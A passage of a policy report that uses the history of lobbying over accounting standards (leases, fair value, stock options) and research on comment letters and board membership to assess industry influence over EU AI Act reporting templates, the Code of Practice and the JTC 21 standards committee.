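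The FASB and IASB worked together on a replacement and published a first draft in 2010. Companies that leased property and equipment sent hundreds of letters about its cost and complexity, and the boards had to issue a second draft in 2013. The final standards came out in 2016, and most listed companies began to apply them in 2019, 43 years after SFAS 13. Both standards make companies report nearly all leases of more than a year as debt, so keeping a lease just below the 90% threshold no longer keeps it out of reported debt.

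The FASB made one notable concession by letting American companies keep spreading the cost of many leases evenly over the years, whereas the IASB has companies report higher costs at the start. American companies also still use the old percentages, but these now mainly affect how a company reports the cost, not whether investors see the debt. Some gaps remain because both boards exempt leases of up to a year and leave out rent that depends on sales.

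### Bank assets in the financial crisis

In 2008, many banks owned mortgage bonds that hardly anyone wanted to buy. They had to report many of these bonds at fair value, which often meant a very low market price. The write-downs reduced their capital, the cushion that regulators require banks to hold against losses. Critics of the rule argued that this would push banks to sell more assets, which would lower prices further and cause more write-downs. Defenders of the rule replied that the losses were real and that investors needed to know about them.

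Standard setters on both sides of the Atlantic gave way within months. European governments and the European Commission wanted the IASB to let banks move assets out of categories reported at fair value, partly because American banks already had a limited right to do this. The Commission threatened to change the rule for EU companies itself. On 13 October 2008, the IASB amended its standard without public consultation. Banks could now reclassify some assets in "rare circumstances" and backdate the change to 1 July, which let them avoid recognizing losses that had already occurred.

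A bank that did this had to keep publishing the fair value of the assets in the notes to its accounts. Its reported profit and often its capital looked better, but investors could still work out the losses it had avoided reporting. The IASB later closed most of this gap with IFRS 9, which companies have applied since 2018. The standard allows banks to reclassify assets only when they change how they manage those assets.

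In the United States, the main pressure came from Congress. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018) describes how the bank rescue act of October 2008 confirmed that the SEC could suspend fair value accounting and ordered it to study the subject. The SEC concluded that fair value had not played a large part in the crisis. Banks then lobbied harder, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on 12 March 2009. The president of the American Bankers Association later said, "We worked that hearing." At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman threatened legislation if the FASB did not act.

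The FASB changed its rules three weeks later, after a comment period of only about two weeks. Banks got more freedom to use their own models to value assets in markets they considered inactive. The board also changed how banks reported lasting declines in the value of bonds. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now trades at $60, and it expects borrowers' defaults to cost it $10. Previously, if the bank judged that the decline was more than temporary, it deducted the full $40 from its profit. Under the new rule, it deducted only the $10 as long as it did not intend to sell the bond and probably would not have to. The other $30 went into a separate part of the accounts called other comprehensive income, which did not count against most banks' core capital at the time.

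These two changes affected investors differently. Investors who knew where to look could still find the $30, just as they could find stock option expenses in a footnote. But when a bank replaced a market price with its own estimate, investors had no independent figure to check it against, as was also the case with goodwill.

The FASB did not undo these changes after the crisis. In 2010, it proposed extending fair value to most financial assets, including ordinary loans, but it abandoned most of the plan after heavy opposition from banks. Its current rules still separate expected defaults from other declines in the price of a bond that a bank does not plan to sell. Some accountants defend this separation because a bank that keeps a bond until it matures may never suffer the rest of the loss. So not every surviving change should be treated as damage from lobbying. The speed with which the board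 made the changes, despite its earlier reluctance, is stronger evidence of political influence.

### Why politicians intervened

In three of these disputes, companies persuaded members of Congress to help them. Bischof and colleagues asked whether such politicians act for their donors or out of their own beliefs about the role of government. They studied the House of Representatives during the fair value debate of 2008–09 and the stock option debate of 2003–04. They measured ideology from members' past votes, on a scale where higher scores are more conservative, and ties to companies by the share of PAC money from firms that would benefit.

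In the fair value debate, a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism went with a 21.6-percentage-point higher probability that a member publicly opposed fair value, compared with 4.8 points for contributions from the financial industry. In the stock option debate, the two effects were almost equal, at 11.0 points for conservatism and 11.2 for contributions.

However, companies tend to give to politicians who already share their views, so it is hard to separate the effect of donations from that of ideology. The study therefore compared two stages of the debate. In autumn 2008, Congress was arguing about whether to rescue banks with public money, and some conservatives saw an accounting change as a way to avoid this. By spring 2009, Congress had approved the rescue, and the remaining dispute about accounting rules was more technical. If ideology had a separate effect, conservatives should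 have been more prominent in the autumn than in the spring.

Bischof and colleagues found that 117 members criticised fair value in the autumn, and that financial firms had supplied an average of 20.9% of their PAC money. Only 45 members did so in the spring, but their average share was 38.7%. Members who spoke only in the autumn had an average ideology score of 0.54, while those who joined in the spring averaged 0.00, about the middle of the scale. Members' arguments also varied with their donations and ideology. Those who criticised specific flaws in fair value accounting got far more of their PAC money from the financial industry than the other critics did, while those who presented the change as an alternative to a bailout were more conservative.

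The stock option debate developed in the other direction. A first bill in 2003 would have blocked any new rule on options. A second would have let the FASB require companies to deduct the cost of options only for their five highest-paid executives, which appealed to members who wanted to limit executive pay. Its new supporters were more liberal than the first bill's, but had similar ties to the companies.

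The comparison assumes that the companies' interests stayed about the same throughout each debate. This is doubtful for the banks, which had more reason to press their allies in March 2009, when a specific change was achievable. So the shift towards members with financial donors may partly reflect harder lobbying, not just the departure of the conservatives. But harder lobbying cannot easily explain why such conservative members led the criticism in the autumn.

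An analyst who investigates political pressure on an AI template by looking only at contributions will miss politicians who have no link to any developer. These politicians may simply oppose regulation, or want to help the country's companies compete with foreign ones. Comparing when each politician spoke and how specific the complaint was is more informative. A member of parliament who objects to the wording of one field in a form has probably heard about it from someone who must fill in the form.

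### Four forms of hollowing out

Hollowing out took four forms in these disputes. Each could also occur in an AI template, and each calls for a different check.

| Form | Accounting case | Possible AI counterpart | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an item to a less visible place | Stock options in a footnote | A test result moves from the Model Report to documents that the AI Office must request | Who still receives the item, and when |
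| Allowing estimates that nobody can verify | Goodwill impairment; banks' own valuations | A developer rates a risk as acceptable without giving the results behind the rating | Whether an outsider could repeat the calculation |
| Setting a threshold that companies can avoid | The 90% test for leases | A developer plans or counts training compute so that the total stays just below 10²⁵ FLOP | Whether many cases fall just below the line |
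| Granting an emergency exception | Reclassified bank assets in 2008 | A regulator postpones reports because of a security crisis or foreign competition | Whether the exception has an end date |

The forms can overlap. For example, the IASB's exception also moved information into the notes, and the FASB's 2009 changes put information in a less visible place and allowed wider use of estimates.

Moving an item does the least damage if the reader is a professional with time to search, and Towers Perrin's results suggest that many investors are. It could do more damage in AI, where the AI Office may have to know that a document exists before it can ask for it, and has to justify each request. Unverifiable estimates are worse for any reader, because even a careful search won't recover the missing figure. The damage from thresholds is somewhere between the two. Analysts could estimate lease debts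 from the footnotes, but a developer that stays below a compute threshold may not have to report anything that would make an estimate possible.

These cases probably understate how often reporting rules are weakened. All four became public fights, and Bischof and colleagues point out that the FASB anticipates opposition and adjusts its proposals to avoid being overruled. If drafters of an AI template drop a field because they expect developers to refuse it, there may be no letter, hearing or vote that records the decision.

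The reversals also suggest that a weakened rule is easier to repair when companies still publish the figures it leaves out. For stock options and leases, a scandal gave standard setters the opportunity to act, but they could also point to figures that companies had kept publishing in footnotes, which showed investors roughly how much was missing. With goodwill, nobody outside the company knew what the right figure would have been, and the FASB decided to keep the weakened rule even after two decades of complaints. If the drafters of a template have to compromise, it may therefore be better to let developers report a precise number to fewer people than to let them replace it with a judgement that nobody can check.

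## Measuring influence from comment letters

When a change to a reporting rule gets no hearing or press coverage, comment letters may be the best record of who asked for it. Researchers use them to learn why companies submit them and whether standard setters do what the companies ask.

### Calculating a success rate

An analyst first collects every letter on a draft, including attachments, because missing one could mean overlooking another supporter of the same request. The analyst then classifies the letter writers as preparers, users, auditors, academics and so on. This requires care because a trade association may repeat the views of companies that also sent their own letters.

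The analyst then breaks each letter into separate requests, such as deleting a field or sending a figure to fewer recipients. Labelling a letter only as "opposed" leaves out the reasons, and respondents may oppose the same draft for opposite reasons, as they did with SFAS 115. Two people should code the same letters independently, ideally without knowing who wrote them.

Researchers then compare the draft with the final text and mark each request as granted, partly granted or refused. The last and hardest step is to estimate how many of the changes the regulator would have made without the requests.

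Suppose preparers ask a regulator to drop eight requirements from a draft template, and the regulator drops five. Their success rate is 5/8, or about 63%. But other groups also opposed three of the eight, and the regulator dropped all three. Of the five that only preparers opposed, the regulator dropped two. That rate, 2/5 or 40%, is a better measure of preparers' influence.

| Who asked to drop the requirement | Requirements | Dropped | Rate |
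|---|---|---|---|
| Preparers and other groups | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Preparers alone | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Nobody | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The bottom row gives a rough idea of what would have changed without the letters. If the regulator drops 10% of the requirements that nobody opposes, we would expect it to drop half a requirement out of the five that preparers opposed, even if they had written none. It dropped two, so the letters might account for about 1.5. That estimate is probably too high, because companies tend to object to badly drafted requirements, which a regulator is more likely to drop anyway. With enough cases, it is better to compare the preparers' 40% with the rate for requirements that only some other group opposed.

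The 40% rate can also understate the preparers' influence because it excludes the three shared requests. The preparers' support may have been decisive for those requests, and the preparers may have recruited some of their allies. Reporting both rates is safest.

Five requests is also a very small sample. With two successes, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Buckmaster, Saniga and Tadesse (1994) analysed letters from seven volumes of the FASB's public record and found no measurable influence by accounting firms or anyone else. But they also argued that studies of this kind generally lack the statistical power to detect influence, so a study that finds none may have had too little data.

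### Why companies and auditors write

Much of this research builds on *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, in which Watts and Zimmerman (1978) asked which companies would support a new rule. In their model, managers care how the rule affects taxes, regulation, their own pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs, such as the unwelcome attention that high profits attract. The model predicts that large companies will favour a rule that lowers their reported earnings, and that other companies will oppose it if the extra bookkeeping would cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Companies' submissions to the FASB on a plan to adjust accounts for inflation fitted the prediction.

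The study explains which side companies take, but not whether the FASB listened to them. It also shows why treating preparers as a single group can mislead. If large and small developers want opposite things from a template, their combined success rate might look average even if one side got everything it wanted.

Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014), in *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, tested whether audit firms lobby for what their clients want, as might be expected since clients pay their fees and usually like flexible rules. They used 865 letters that the largest audit firms sent the FASB about 149 draft standards between 1973 and 2006. They searched the letters for words such as "reliable" and "reliability", and an assistant checked whether each passage complained that the draft would make accounts less reliable. The firms made this complaint in 98 letters.

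A complaint may be justified, so two experienced assistants who did not know the study's purpose judged for themselves whether each draft would reduce reliability. The main tests used the 737 letters on the 127 drafts that the assistants judged would reduce reliability, and examined when auditors were more likely to object to those drafts.

Auditors objected more in periods with many lawsuits against audit firms or heavy SEC enforcement. They objected less when a draft extended the use of fair value, which the FASB increasingly favoured. But Allen and colleagues found no evidence that auditors lobbied for their clients' flexibility. They tried several measures of what clients wanted, including the clients' size, growth prospects and share volatility. They also looked at rules for single industries and at drafts that attracted many letters, where clients presumably cared most. Auditors raised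 concerns about reliability more often on the drafts that attracted many letters.

This result is weaker than it may appear. Allen and colleagues inferred clients' wishes from company data because reading the clients' own letters would have meant coding tens of thousands of them. They say it would be premature to rule out an effect, and audit firms did side with companies on goodwill. Still, the study is a reason to read what auditors, or future AI evaluators, write before counting them as allies of the companies they check.

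### Whether the board listens

Studies of whether letters change the final standard have produced mixed results. *Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board* reviews several of them. In Australia, Coombes and Stokes found that final standards reflected the majority view in the letters. Giner and Arce, who read 539 letters on the IASB's stock option standard, found that the board changed only one of the three proposals that most respondents opposed.

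*Negative Tone* was followed by a much larger study by the same researchers, covering the IASB's standards on financial instruments, such as loans and bonds. They used 1,695 letters, which contained 5,078 answers to 70 questions about proposed changes. Four people separately judged whether the board had gone ahead with each proposal. They disagreed about 14 of the 70 and settled these by discussion, which shows how hard it can be to say what changed even with both texts available. They found that the board had not carried through 28 of the proposals, or 40%.

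To measure opposition, the researchers scored each answer by its negative words, after removing words such as "loss" that merely name the subject in a standard about financial assets. The probability that the board would abandon the proposal was just over 40% for an answer of average negativity and just under 45% for an answer one standard deviation more negative. Stating disagreement outright made no consistent difference.

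The researchers suggest that boards resist blunt opposition but respond to argument. Alternatively, respondents may write more critically when a proposal has real flaws, which the board would have reason to fix. The 5,078 answers also concern only 70 decisions, so they provide less evidence than 5,078 independent answers would.

The board was about ten percentage points less likely to abandon a proposal when the criticism came from the financial industry, a difference that appeared mainly after the 2008 crisis. Regulators' criticism was more successful. Comment letters miss some of the banks' influence in those years, because the IASB's October 2008 concession to them left no letters. The study also left out two drafts that may have been among the opponents' biggest victories, because the board withdrew them completely and there was no final text to compare them with.

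*International Accounting Standard Setting* (Shields 2014), a doctoral thesis, covers the same group of standards from 2001 to 2012 and also measures the negativity of letters. All the major groups had some influence overall, but only the business community influenced disclosure requirements, the rules on what companies must reveal. American opponents were also more likely to block a proposal than opponents from elsewhere. The disclosure result is the most relevant to AI templates, which consist almost entirely of disclosure requirements. But the thesis and *Negative Tone* overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

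### Following citations in SEC rules

When an American agency adopts a rule, the law requires it to respond to substantive comments. The SEC often cites particular letters in footnotes when it explains a change, so researchers can link letters to outcomes more directly.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, used these footnotes to study 25 SEC rules on corporate governance from 2007 to 2023 and more than 6,600 letters about them. They had a language model classify each letter by whether it favoured managers. For every material change to a rule, they found the letters the SEC cited and checked whether the change went the way each letter writer wanted.

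Over 96% of letters from listed companies favoured managers, for example by asking for less oversight of their decisions, compared with only 22.9% of letters from institutional investors. Each letter's score was the number of changes in its favour minus the number against it. Companies' letters scored 0.354 higher than academics' letters, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and received 69.4% more citations. The difference remained after controlling for the letters' length and sophistication, so the SEC may give companies more weight because they can afford to challenge a rule in court.

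Share prices moved when the SEC's final rules came out, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that the SEC had not simply proposed stricter rules than it wanted and then retreated as planned. They argue that investors would have seen a planned retreat coming, so prices should not have reacted to it. Over three days, shares fell by 0.718% relative to the market for companies whose letters were cited for changes favouring managers, and rose by 0.676% for companies whose pro-management letters were not cited for such changes. This is good evidence that the final rules surprised investors, but it does not prove that the letters caused the changes. The SEC could have softened a rule for other reasons and then cited whatever letters supported the decision.

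*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, gives some support to this suspicion. It reports on a larger study of more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC cited experts, including academics, far more often than their influence on the final rules would predict. Citations therefore partly measure how useful a letter is for justifying a rule. This does not explain the companies' lead over academics in the other study, since it would inflate the academics' citations.

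Downing and colleagues also compared about 395,000 answers with the text of the SEC's proposed rules and its final decisions. Companies' answers agreed with the proposal 64% of the time, against 39% for retail investors (individuals who buy shares for themselves). Among answers to the same question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the proposal. Their advantage was only 1.2 points for provisions the SEC went on to adopt. For provisions it dropped, companies were 8.8 points less likely than average to have got what they wanted, and retail investors were about 7 points more likely.

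So most of the companies' advantage was already in the draft. An analyst who looked only at later changes might conclude that companies had hardly any influence. But the study measures agreement rather than cause, and a company may like a proposal it did nothing to bring about.

The two SEC studies seem to disagree about how much companies influence a rule after its draft appears. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues looked only at governance rules, which often affect managers' own power and pay. The two studies also use different comparison groups for companies.

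### What letters leave out

The most obvious gap in comment letters is private meetings. Downing and colleagues found that companies that met SEC officials were about 7.2 percentage points more likely to agree with the resulting proposals. Meetings accompanied 15% of companies' answers but only about 1% of retail investors'. A company may also write a letter mainly to put on record an argument it has already won in private.

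The success rate can be especially misleading if drafters leave out everything they think developers might object to. Developers will then ask for few changes and may be refused most of them, so their success rate will look low even though they influenced the draft. One check is to compare the first draft with what users had already asked for, or with what similar rules elsewhere require.

Some letters inform the regulator rather than pressure it. For example, a developer might explain that nobody can measure energy use the way a draft template requires, and the drafters might then correct the field. In a simple count, this would be counted as a successful request, although the correction may benefit everyone.

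The method of Allen and colleagues offers a partial solution. Reviewers who do not know who made a request could judge whether its technical argument is sound. If regulators grant developers' requests only when the arguments are good, developers are probably supplying useful information. If regulators also grant developers' poorly argued requests, but not those of other groups, pressure or access is a better explanation. However, such reviewers may be hard to find, as in Ramanna's thin markets.

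### The consultation on general-purpose AI in 2024

The European AI Office consulted the public on general-purpose AI from 30 July to 18 September 2024, after extending an earlier deadline of 10 September. Its consultation document, *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), lists questions on systemic risk, the summary of training content, and what developers should document for authorities and downstream providers. These subjects cover most of what the EU templates now contain.

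However, respondents had no draft to comment on. The AI Office planned to use their answers as the basis for the first draft of the Code of Practice, so the consultation resembles the discussion document that may come before an exposure draft. No requirements had been proposed yet, so a researcher cannot count how many were dropped after the consultation. The researcher could instead check which requests appeared in the first draft and compare them with Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act. If the annexes already required what a respondent asked for, its appearance in the draft is not evidence of the respondent's influence.

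The feedback that participants gave on the Code's three drafts is the closer equivalent of comment letters. According to a document request by the researcher Mateus Carvalho, published on the website AsktheEU, the Commission holds about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 379 on the second and 265 on the third. Some participants may have filled in more than one form per draft.

Sources differ slightly on the number of responses to the original consultation. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) put it at almost 430 in September 2024, and the Commission later wrote of more than 430. Carvalho's request refers to 427 documents. Correspondence about other requests mentions about 22 documents from model providers, 11 from public authorities and 60 from other industry organisations. Model providers therefore supplied about 5% of the documents,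 but this share is a poor measure of their influence, since drafters may give far more weight to some responses than to others.

The consultation document stated that contributions "may be made publicly available", but it provided only for a summary of aggregated data, without direct quotations. Readers may learn from such a summary how many respondents wanted a particular field, but not who requested it.

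Some organisations have published their own responses, including Homo Digitalis (2024), a digital rights group; COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain; SAA, which represents screenwriters and directors; and Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, has published its feedback on the Code's first draft. These are useful examples, but a sample of published responses would be weak evidence of what the largest AI developers wanted, because the organisations that publish are often those that campaign in public anyway.

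Researchers have therefore turned to the EU's law on access to documents. Three requests show how slow this is:

| Applicant | Date of request | What the applicant asked for | What the Commission sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veale | January 2025 | All responses, later narrowed to 15 documents | 16 attachments, without the files that respondents had uploaded |
| Gorwa | January 2025 | All responses, later narrowed to the 22 from model providers | 5 attachments, then 14 |
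| Carvalho | December 2025 | Responses on systemic risk, feedback on the drafts and other records | 6, 2 and 9 attachments |

Veale pointed out in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* that at least eight responses had come with one or more further files, and that these missing uploads often contained the whole substance of the response. The AI Office had invited respondents to upload the files and provided a template. Veale appealed in September 2025. The Commission missed its deadline for answering and replied later. It also registered the matter as a new case, for which it missed another deadline in December.

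Gorwa's request in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'* matters most for measuring developers' influence. The Commission sent at most 19 attachments for 22 documents, and some were probably cover letters, so Gorwa probably did not receive the full set.

In February 2026, the Commission asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15 documents. Obtaining all 427 responses would take 29 requests of that size, but the Commission told Veale that applicants may not split a large request into several smaller ones. When Veale's address turned out to be in London, the Commission also said that it had stopped accepting requests from non-EU citizens in December 2024, but it still processed the request.

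Too few responses are available to calculate a reliable success rate for developers. A small pilot study may be possible if the researchers pool the responses they have received. They could compare the first draft with what model providers and public authorities wanted on one subject, such as how precisely developers should report training compute. This would test the coding method and might turn up an interesting case, but it could not show who had more influence overall.

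Citations cannot be used to trace the influence of comment letters. The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* gave the chairs of the Code's working groups the job of synthesising the submissions. Without a record of which submissions led to which passages, an outsider can only compare the texts and guess. Developers could also make their case elsewhere, including in workshops for model providers, so even a full set of responses would show only part of their influence.

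### What a regulator would have to publish

For researchers to carry out the full test on an AI template, the regulator would have to publish:

- every response and attachment, with the name and type of each organisation, and confidential passages blacked out
- every draft, with a list of the changes made since the previous one
- the reason for each important change, and the responses that supported or opposed it, including requests the drafters refused
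- the dates and subjects of meetings with drafters, starting before the first draft
- fields that the drafters considered but left out of the first draft, with their reasons

The first two items are enough to calculate a success rate, and the third lets researchers trace citations as Du and colleagues did. The last two would help researchers study meetings and requirements that never reached a draft. The list of abandoned fields is probably the hardest to get, because drafters who expect to publish their reasons may stop writing down the awkward ones.

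Publishing the responses should be much easier. The rules in Du and colleagues' sample attracted more than 260 letters each on average, and researchers could collect the complete set. Publishing about 430 responses to a consultation that warned respondents about publication is a similar task. If the AI Office asks for consent to publish when it next revises the templates, and requires respondents to put trade secrets in a separate file, it can release the rest without reviewing each document in response to individual requests.

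## Checking the membership and funding of boards and technical committees

Comment letters record what outsiders asked a drafting body to change. But in the SEC rules that Downing and colleagues studied, most of the companies' advantage was already in the proposal when the comment period began. An analyst therefore also needs to know who wrote the first text and who paid for the work.

For any drafting body, the things to look up are:

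- who appoints the members and decides whether they stay
- where the members worked before, and who pays them while they serve
- who funds the body, and whether a funder could withdraw
- who prepares the first text
- who interprets the text once companies start using it

Annual reports, biographies and declarations of interests usually show members' appointments, careers and funding. Finding out who drafts a template often takes interviews, because a committee's chair may write very little of it. The people who interpret the template are easy to overlook. A field that calls for a "sufficiently detailed" description can require a lot or almost nothing, depending on who answers companies' questions about it.

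### Whether members' careers affect the rules

FASB members serve full-time and must cut ties with former employers, but their earlier careers still seem related to the standards they propose. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, collected the biographies of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served between 1973 and 2007. For each of 149 exposure drafts, they averaged the backgrounds of the people in office at the time. They compared these averages with 908 letters the largest audit firms had written about the drafts.

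They looked at relevance and reliability, the two qualities that the FASB then considered most important in accounting. Relevance is how much a figure helps someone make a decision, and reliability is how far they can depend on it. An estimate of what an office building is worth today may be more relevant than the price its owner paid in 1980, but it is usually less reliable.

Auditors tended to see the FASB's drafts as increasing relevance and reducing reliability when more of its members had worked in investment banking or investment management, partly because these members were more likely to propose fair value. Auditors also saw drafts as less reliable when members had served longer on average. Members' experience in auditing made no measurable difference, although one might expect former auditors to prefer figures that are easy to defend in court. Auditors considered drafts more reliable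 and less relevant when the board had more Democrats, but this pattern disappeared once Allen and Ramanna accounted for members' financial careers.

With so few regulators, one unusual person could have produced these results. Allen and Ramanna therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out one regulator at a time, and the main findings held.

The cause is harder to establish. Members from finance may have brought a belief in market values to the board. But the financial industry was also growing, and its political influence may have both put more of its veterans on the board and created demand for fair value. Allen and Ramanna could not rule this out. A drafter's career is therefore a reason to examine particular fields of an AI template more closely, but it does not show that the drafter favoured a former employer.

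### When members stop voting like their sponsors

The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, the FASB's parent body, choose the board's members. Historically, sponsoring organisations that represented groups such as auditors elected those trustees, so one might expect board members to vote as the sponsors wanted. *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014) tested this by matching 762 votes on 152 standards to the positions the sponsors took in their comment letters.

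The study divides members by whether they joined before or after the end of 1985, when the FASB completed the main part of its conceptual framework, a set of principles for writing standards. The biggest question in that project was whether to define profit as the change in the value of what a company owns and owes (the asset-and-liability view) or as what it earned in a period minus the cost of earning it (the revenue-and-expense view).

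Many people who dealt with the FASB disliked the asset-and-liability view. In an earlier draft, Chakravarthy mentions an audit firm's letter that cited a study in which respondents preferred the alternative by more than 11 to 1. The framework combined elements of both views, and readers at the time thought it only slightly favoured assets and liabilities. Yet in a 1998 publication, the FASB said its definitions had left "no doubt" that the board endorsed the asset-and-liability view. Later interpretation seems to have settled a question that the framework had left fairly open.

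Members chosen after 1985 voted less like their sponsors and more like one another than earlier members did. Both shifts were linked to standards that favoured the asset-and-liability view, which usually meant more use of fair value. Dissent became rarer, and more of it came from members who thought a standard did not go far enough. In 149 votes on 22 later fair-value standards, all but one of the dissents called for even greater use of fair value.

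Sponsors represent interest groups, and members who vote against them may simply be exercising their own professional judgement. Chakravarthy (2018), in *Ideological diversity in standard setting*, found that sponsors disagreed with standards more often after the framework was introduced, and that the standards' reliance on the framework accounted for all of the increase. A shared framework should instead make members agree more, much as judges who follow precedent tend to agree.

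Alternatively, the trustees may have begun to pick people who already agreed with the board. Ten people who had signed sponsors' comment letters later joined the FASB. Those chosen after 1985 had been more favourable to the board's proposals than signatories who were never chosen, while those chosen earlier had been less favourable. Chakravarthy also found that changes in members' views after they joined did not explain the results.

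However, ten people is a small number, and the trustees choose members in private. Candidates with other views may have turned the job down. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s may also have both increased demand for fair-value accounting and brought people from finance onto the board.

The dissents are the best evidence that views narrowed, since members who were merely independent should sometimes have argued for less fair value. A board can be independent of its sponsors and still have nobody left who would seriously object. The same could happen to a panel of academics, such as the chairs of the EU Code. If they all thought that tests of dangerous capabilities mattered most, they might neglect template fields on how a company uses its models internally, even if no lobbyist asked them to. An analyst should therefore compare what drafters have published as well as where they have worked.

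### Who pays for the board

Before 2002, the FASB's parent body relied on donations from audit firms and companies, and on sales of publications. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that year after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, replaced the donations with a levy on listed companies. Each company must pay in proportion to its market value and can no longer stop paying because it dislikes a standard. The Act also allows the SEC to recognise a standard setter only if most of its trustees have had no association with an audit firm for at least two years.

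The IASB is a private body, so it cannot impose a levy on companies. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, depends on contributions from governments and national bodies, some of which collect levies. The foundation also receives money from the large audit networks and sells publications and licences. In principle, a contributor could give less if it disliked the board's decisions.

Donors to a standard-setting body may expect access in return. In 2002, US Senate investigators released an email from Enron's lead auditor at Arthur Andersen about a request that Enron give money to the parent body of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). According to the email, an Enron executive wanted to know whether a donation would bring any formal or informal access to the rule-making process.

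The effect of the American levy is hard to isolate because the scandals that led to it also weakened companies' position in disputes with the FASB, and because members had begun to vote less like their sponsors long before the Act. Two years after the Act, the board won the dispute over stock options that it had lost in 1994. But in 2009 it gave way on fair value, although no bank could withhold its fee. The levy probably made the FASB less dependent on companies, but it could not protect the board from Congress.

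A levy would not have protected the IASB in October 2008 either, because the European Commission could have carried out its threat no matter who funded the board.

### The committee that writes standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, formed a committee called JTC 21 in 2021 to write them. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21's current work does not cover the templates for general-purpose models. But the Act allows developers to rely on the Code only until a standard for those models appears, so a standards committee may eventually replace the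 Code's drafters.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
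| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of JTC 21. The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry still had a majority. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, about a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

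Neither figure is very reliable. The Commission says more than 200 experts take part, so the campaign group missed many of them. Its list may also overrepresent consultants, if they are keener than civil servants to advertise their role on LinkedIn. The survey relies on what experts reported about themselves. Much of the difference could come from how each count treats consultants. If all 24 consultants on the campaign group's list counted as independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to publicly name their clients, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

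Who votes may matter more than the number of members. National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's drafts, while the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though they must present their national committee's agreed position.

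An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), measures adopted in October 2025 allow JTC 21 to use small drafting groups of experts who are already active, and to skip the final formal vote. These measures may speed up standards that are already late, but they make knowing who is in those groups more important.

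The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows why the first text matters. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. An expert on both committees said large American technology companies pushed for the EU to adopt the standard. But it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit.

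The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee. JTC 21 decided to go through the standard line by line, and the Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The additional scrutiny in Europe caught the problem, but a mismatch confined to one field of a form might have been much harder to notice.

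Seven Commission officials also observe JTC 21, and the Commission's own staff, rather than outside consultants, will assess the finished standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Even so, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the expected standard on accuracy gives general metrics but no threshold that a system must reach.

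Outsiders have had less success finding out who does what. Under JTC 21's code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and the committee's working documents are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case in November 2026. The case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply shows no finding of maladministration, but the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

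### The Hiroshima framework, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then prepared a questionnaire on how developers apply the code. Some of the largest developers helped pilot it in 2024. When the OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025, it named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had promised to fill it in.

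A pilot can reveal questions that companies misunderstand or cannot answer, but it also lets them object to questions they find inconvenient. If only developers test a form, the drafters learn how hard it is to complete but not whether the answers are useful. Finding out which changes the testers obtained would require the pilot version, the final version and the testers' comments. Developers may have had little need to object, however. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified, so a company can answer a difficult question vaguely.

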